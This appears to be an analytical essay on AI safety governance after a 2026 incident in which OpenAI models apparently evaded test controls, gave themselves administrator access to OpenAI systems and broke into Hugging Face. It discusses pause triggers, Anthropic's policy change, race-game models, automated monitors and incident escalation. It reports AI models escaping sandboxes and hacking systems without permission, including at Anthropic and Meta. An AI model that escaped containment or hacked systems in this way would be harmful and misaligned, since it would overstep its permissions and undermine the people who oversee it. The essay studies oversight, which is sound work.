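On 5 July OpenAI found that models had taken administrator control of one of its own services, and two days later it was testing again. The new fact on 20 July was that another company had been attacked. The broad halt therefore came only after the first serious harm to an outsider, although OpenAI already had good evidence that the models would break the rules.

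### What the dates show about the two triggers

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. That may be fair for some of the safeguards, but it doesn't fit the dates of the training pause, which OpenAI places directly after the incident. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that Astra might be at the "Critical" level. The pause was already under way by then, so the threshold can't have started it.

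By contrast, no incident involving Astra had come to light before the restrictions of 7 August. The evidence came from tests and expert assessments over the previous few days. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July another model from Astra's family gave itself administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems, which may have made the company quicker to act on worrying test results. Earlier models had reached the framework's "High" level without a pause, though "High" demands less than "Critical".

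The hold on the largest training run can't be attributed to one trigger rather than the other. The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI had reason to delay it both because its research environment had proved insecure and because the model to be trained there might be unusually dangerous. If the hold began with the first halts on 20 July, it lasted a little over five weeks.

The two triggers also affected the amount of training very differently. After 20 July, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply because OpenAI had temporarily shut down a service that training relied on. In the week after 7 August, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Those models' share grew by 17.2%, which implies that Astra had been using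 about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

That result is good if Astra was the danger, but poor if the danger is how quickly all of the company's models are improving, because researchers moved their experiments elsewhere.

### How OpenAI's threshold works

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into levels and ties safeguards to each. A model is at the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

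- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

A threshold like this can halt work before anything has gone wrong, which makes it useful for failures too serious to allow even once. Its weakness is measurement, because "many" and "well-defended" have no exact meaning, and the developer runs the tests and interprets the results.

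OpenAI was cautious in August, acting when it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, after more tests, it believed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both this conclusion and a plan to release the model soon.

The framework allows this because reaching the threshold requires added safeguards, and development can continue once they are good enough. Forlini describes a commitment to pause development so that the company has time to work out the safeguards. OpenAI itself judged that they were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

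The second comparison is encouraging but narrow, because OpenAI had spent weeks training against the behaviour seen in July, and it warns that future incidents may not resemble that one. A 91.5% refusal rate also means that about one in twelve requests is not refused, and OpenAI relies on other filters and monitoring to catch those.

The largest training run had restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI published these figures. Outsiders had known since 18 August that OpenAI wanted more evidence of safety first, but they couldn't check whether it had met that condition before the run resumed.

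OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level, according to its safety report on the launch. It planned to give only a small group of testers the strongest hacking abilities at first, then expand access for defenders. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits also block some legitimate work to repair flaws.

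### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

Anthropic had written the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

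On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't confidently say they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that better models were out before the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments.

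Competition drove these changes. An Anthropic executive questioned whether unilateral promises made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy replaces the promise with a distinction between what Anthropic will do regardless of others and what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

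*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, offers the most careful criticism. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and that the new reports leave the company assessing itself. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

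Williams and Freund were nevertheless fairly positive overall, arguing that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They add that a threshold that triggers a damaging pause gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it. OpenAI's behaviour six months later is some evidence against this pessimism. It announced that Astra might be at the Critical level when it could have kept quiet, and it restricted work on the model while its main rival carried on. But the restrictions reduced its total training only slightly, so nobody yet knows whether a company would keep a promise that meant falling months behind.

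Version 3.0 also removed its references to hacking, which the old policy had listed only as an ability under assessment. A finding like OpenAI's about Astra would not have crossed any threshold in Version 3.0. Whether a test result halts anything therefore depends first on which dangers a company chose to include in its policy.

### Anthropic and Meta after their own incidents

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Neither appears to have paused training in response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. Axios also reported Meta's disclosure, without mentioning a pause at Meta.

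In Anthropic's incidents, staff had accidentally given the models internet access during tests meant to run without it, whereas OpenAI's models got around the barrier themselves. Anthropic could therefore correct the access settings without having to doubt every barrier it had built. But the models at both companies used the access to enter systems without permission, and correcting the settings doesn't fix that fault in the models. The difference in how the models got online made a narrower reaction than OpenAI's defensible, but it doesn't justify having no halt at all unless Anthropic had other good evidence about how its models behave.

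### Why a warning might not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a limited disaster would not make competing AI developers slow down unless it also changed what they stand to gain or lose. People who worry about AI have often hoped that such a disaster would frighten developers into slowing down.

In the simplest version, two rivals race to deploy an extremely powerful AI system, and the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of winning, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the harm that each rival suffers in a disaster. The expected payoffs are:

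leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The follower suffers the disaster too, so the term containing *D* cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster would be. A player without a rival would wait until *V* exceeded (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because each player there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

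The table uses invented numbers, with *I* at 10. The two columns show how large the prize must be before a player deploys.

| What the player believes | With a rival | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of safety, disaster costs 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| A warning doubles the cost of disaster to 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| A warning cuts the chance of safety to 50% instead | 20 | 120 |
| Disaster costs 200, and a rival's system would be only 75% safe | 0 | 62.5 |
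| Disaster costs 200, and the deployer alone would owe a further 100 | 37.5 | 87.5 |

Tan's main point about warnings is that doubling the harm of a disaster does not change the race. But if players think they are more careful than their rivals, the same warning makes them hurry, because losing the race now looks more dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a similar argument from Anthropic's scaling policy, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

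But the Hugging Face incident mainly showed that capable models get around controls more easily than OpenAI had assumed, and revealed little about how bad a disaster would be. It should therefore have lowered *π*, which does not cancel because an unsafe system wins its owner nothing. In the third row, the bar for deployment rises from 12.5 to 20. Tan's conclusion is too strong for warnings of this kind.

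The cancellation also depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If your rival would stop when you stop, waiting does reduce the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms facing a high risk of disaster and finds that each would prefer to stop if and only if the others did. But they can't observe each other well, so each waits for another to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that the delay between building a model and releasing it makes cheating on an agreement more attractive, because a firm can gain a large lead before its rival notices. OpenAI's two-week pause illustrates the difficulty, since rivals could hardly have matched a stop that was announced after it was over.

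*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how strong the pressure to race is, and finds that greater danger makes a racing laboratory less willing to wait. If development at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay only if this cut the hazard by 1.7% a month. Laboratories under a common rule would accept the same delay for about a seventh of that reduction. If the chance were 75%, the racing laboratory would require an 8.3% cut, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

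### Testing the model on OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pause contradicts Tan only weakly. A leading competitor did slow down after a warning while another did not, but the pause was short, and the race in 2026 had several competitors sharing a market, not one winner who took everything.

The incident also caused problems for OpenAI that its rivals didn't share. The Alabama attorney general's office sent the company a subpoena, and other states told it to preserve documents. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit on AI safety, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Private costs like these don't cancel in Tan's equations, because the follower doesn't bear them. In the last row of the table, a private cost of 100 triples the bar for deploying against a rival.

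So the pause can be explained as a change in payoffs, which Tan's argument allows for. That makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any embarrassing incident harms the company in some way. A better test would be an incident from which a laboratory learned a lot about the danger but suffered no legal or reputational harm. If the laboratory then stopped for long enough to lose its lead, that would be a counterexample to Tan's argument.

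OpenAI was also near the front of the race, where a few weeks are easier to spare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a game in which they chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's choices and habits formed early in the game all pushed them towards unsafe moves, so a taste for risk alone couldn't explain the results. The game is only loosely like running an AI company, but it gives a reason to expect less restraint from a laboratory in third or fourth place.

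Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A developer could put up money that it would forfeit for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. The sum would have to be twice *D* to make private and social interests match. Tan admits nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still help. The alternative is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers in the table's first row, 40% would be enough.

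### Who decides whether to stop

OpenAI's most concrete change is that it now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Automated monitors now watch training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for Astra they watch all tool use. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page those teams.

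This reverses the position of the on-call staff in June, who let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Suppose 20 such alarms include one real breach, and staff can clear 90% of the false ones within half an hour. About two false alarms and the real one will remain, so an alarm that has lasted 30 minutes has roughly a one-in-three chance of being real. Those odds clearly justify pausing a single training run. The numbers are invented, but unresolved alarms will usually be more likely to be real than the average alarm, because staff will already have cleared the easy ones.

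The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The company had improved that system using lessons from the incident, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch something new. The rule also wouldn't have covered the sign in late May, which a team of people noticed but didn't pass on to those who needed it. For such cases, OpenAI is writing clearer instructions on when to raise a concern, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it.

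Governments need to hear about some incidents as well. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. An incident goes straight to the highest level of escalation if an AI system helps with weapons of mass destruction, if someone steals a model's underlying files, or if the developer loses control, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Other criteria cover the severity of harm, whether it crosses borders or can't be undone, near misses, and links to earlier incidents with the same cause.

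The researchers worked through ten documented incidents to see where each would end up.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hacking with AI help; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
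| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; a company's failure to report a violent user |

The criteria worked best on sudden, serious events clearly caused by AI, and less well on harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation would count as a severe incident. Gomez and colleagues had to group such cases before the cases reached the level for escalation. Even then, neither the chatbot cases nor the deepfakes scored as "severe" in any category on the written scale, so the result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement. For harms like these, the paper recommends watching for an abnormal rise in the rate, as banks do with fraud.

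Ten incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the people who designed the criteria also chose the cases and judged the results. The exercise is more useful for finding gaps in existing law. Both the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law mostly require reports only after confirmed harm. Under the California law, even the theft of a model's files counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

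The Hugging Face incident came later, so it wasn't among the ten cases. It looks like a loss of developer control, which would have called for immediate escalation without proof of harm. The signs in May, June and early July also had enough of a common cause to count as a pattern. But Gomez and colleagues' example of loss of control, an agent that attacked a software maintainer, received only an alert, so incidents in that category don't always lead to escalation.

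Even perfect criteria would have helped little in June, because only OpenAI knew about the signs and its staff hadn't put them together. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting on similar grounds, since developers see most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it. Their criteria also cover only who is told about an incident. Someone would still need the authority to stop the system, and on 27 June the people closest to that decision thought the test could go on.
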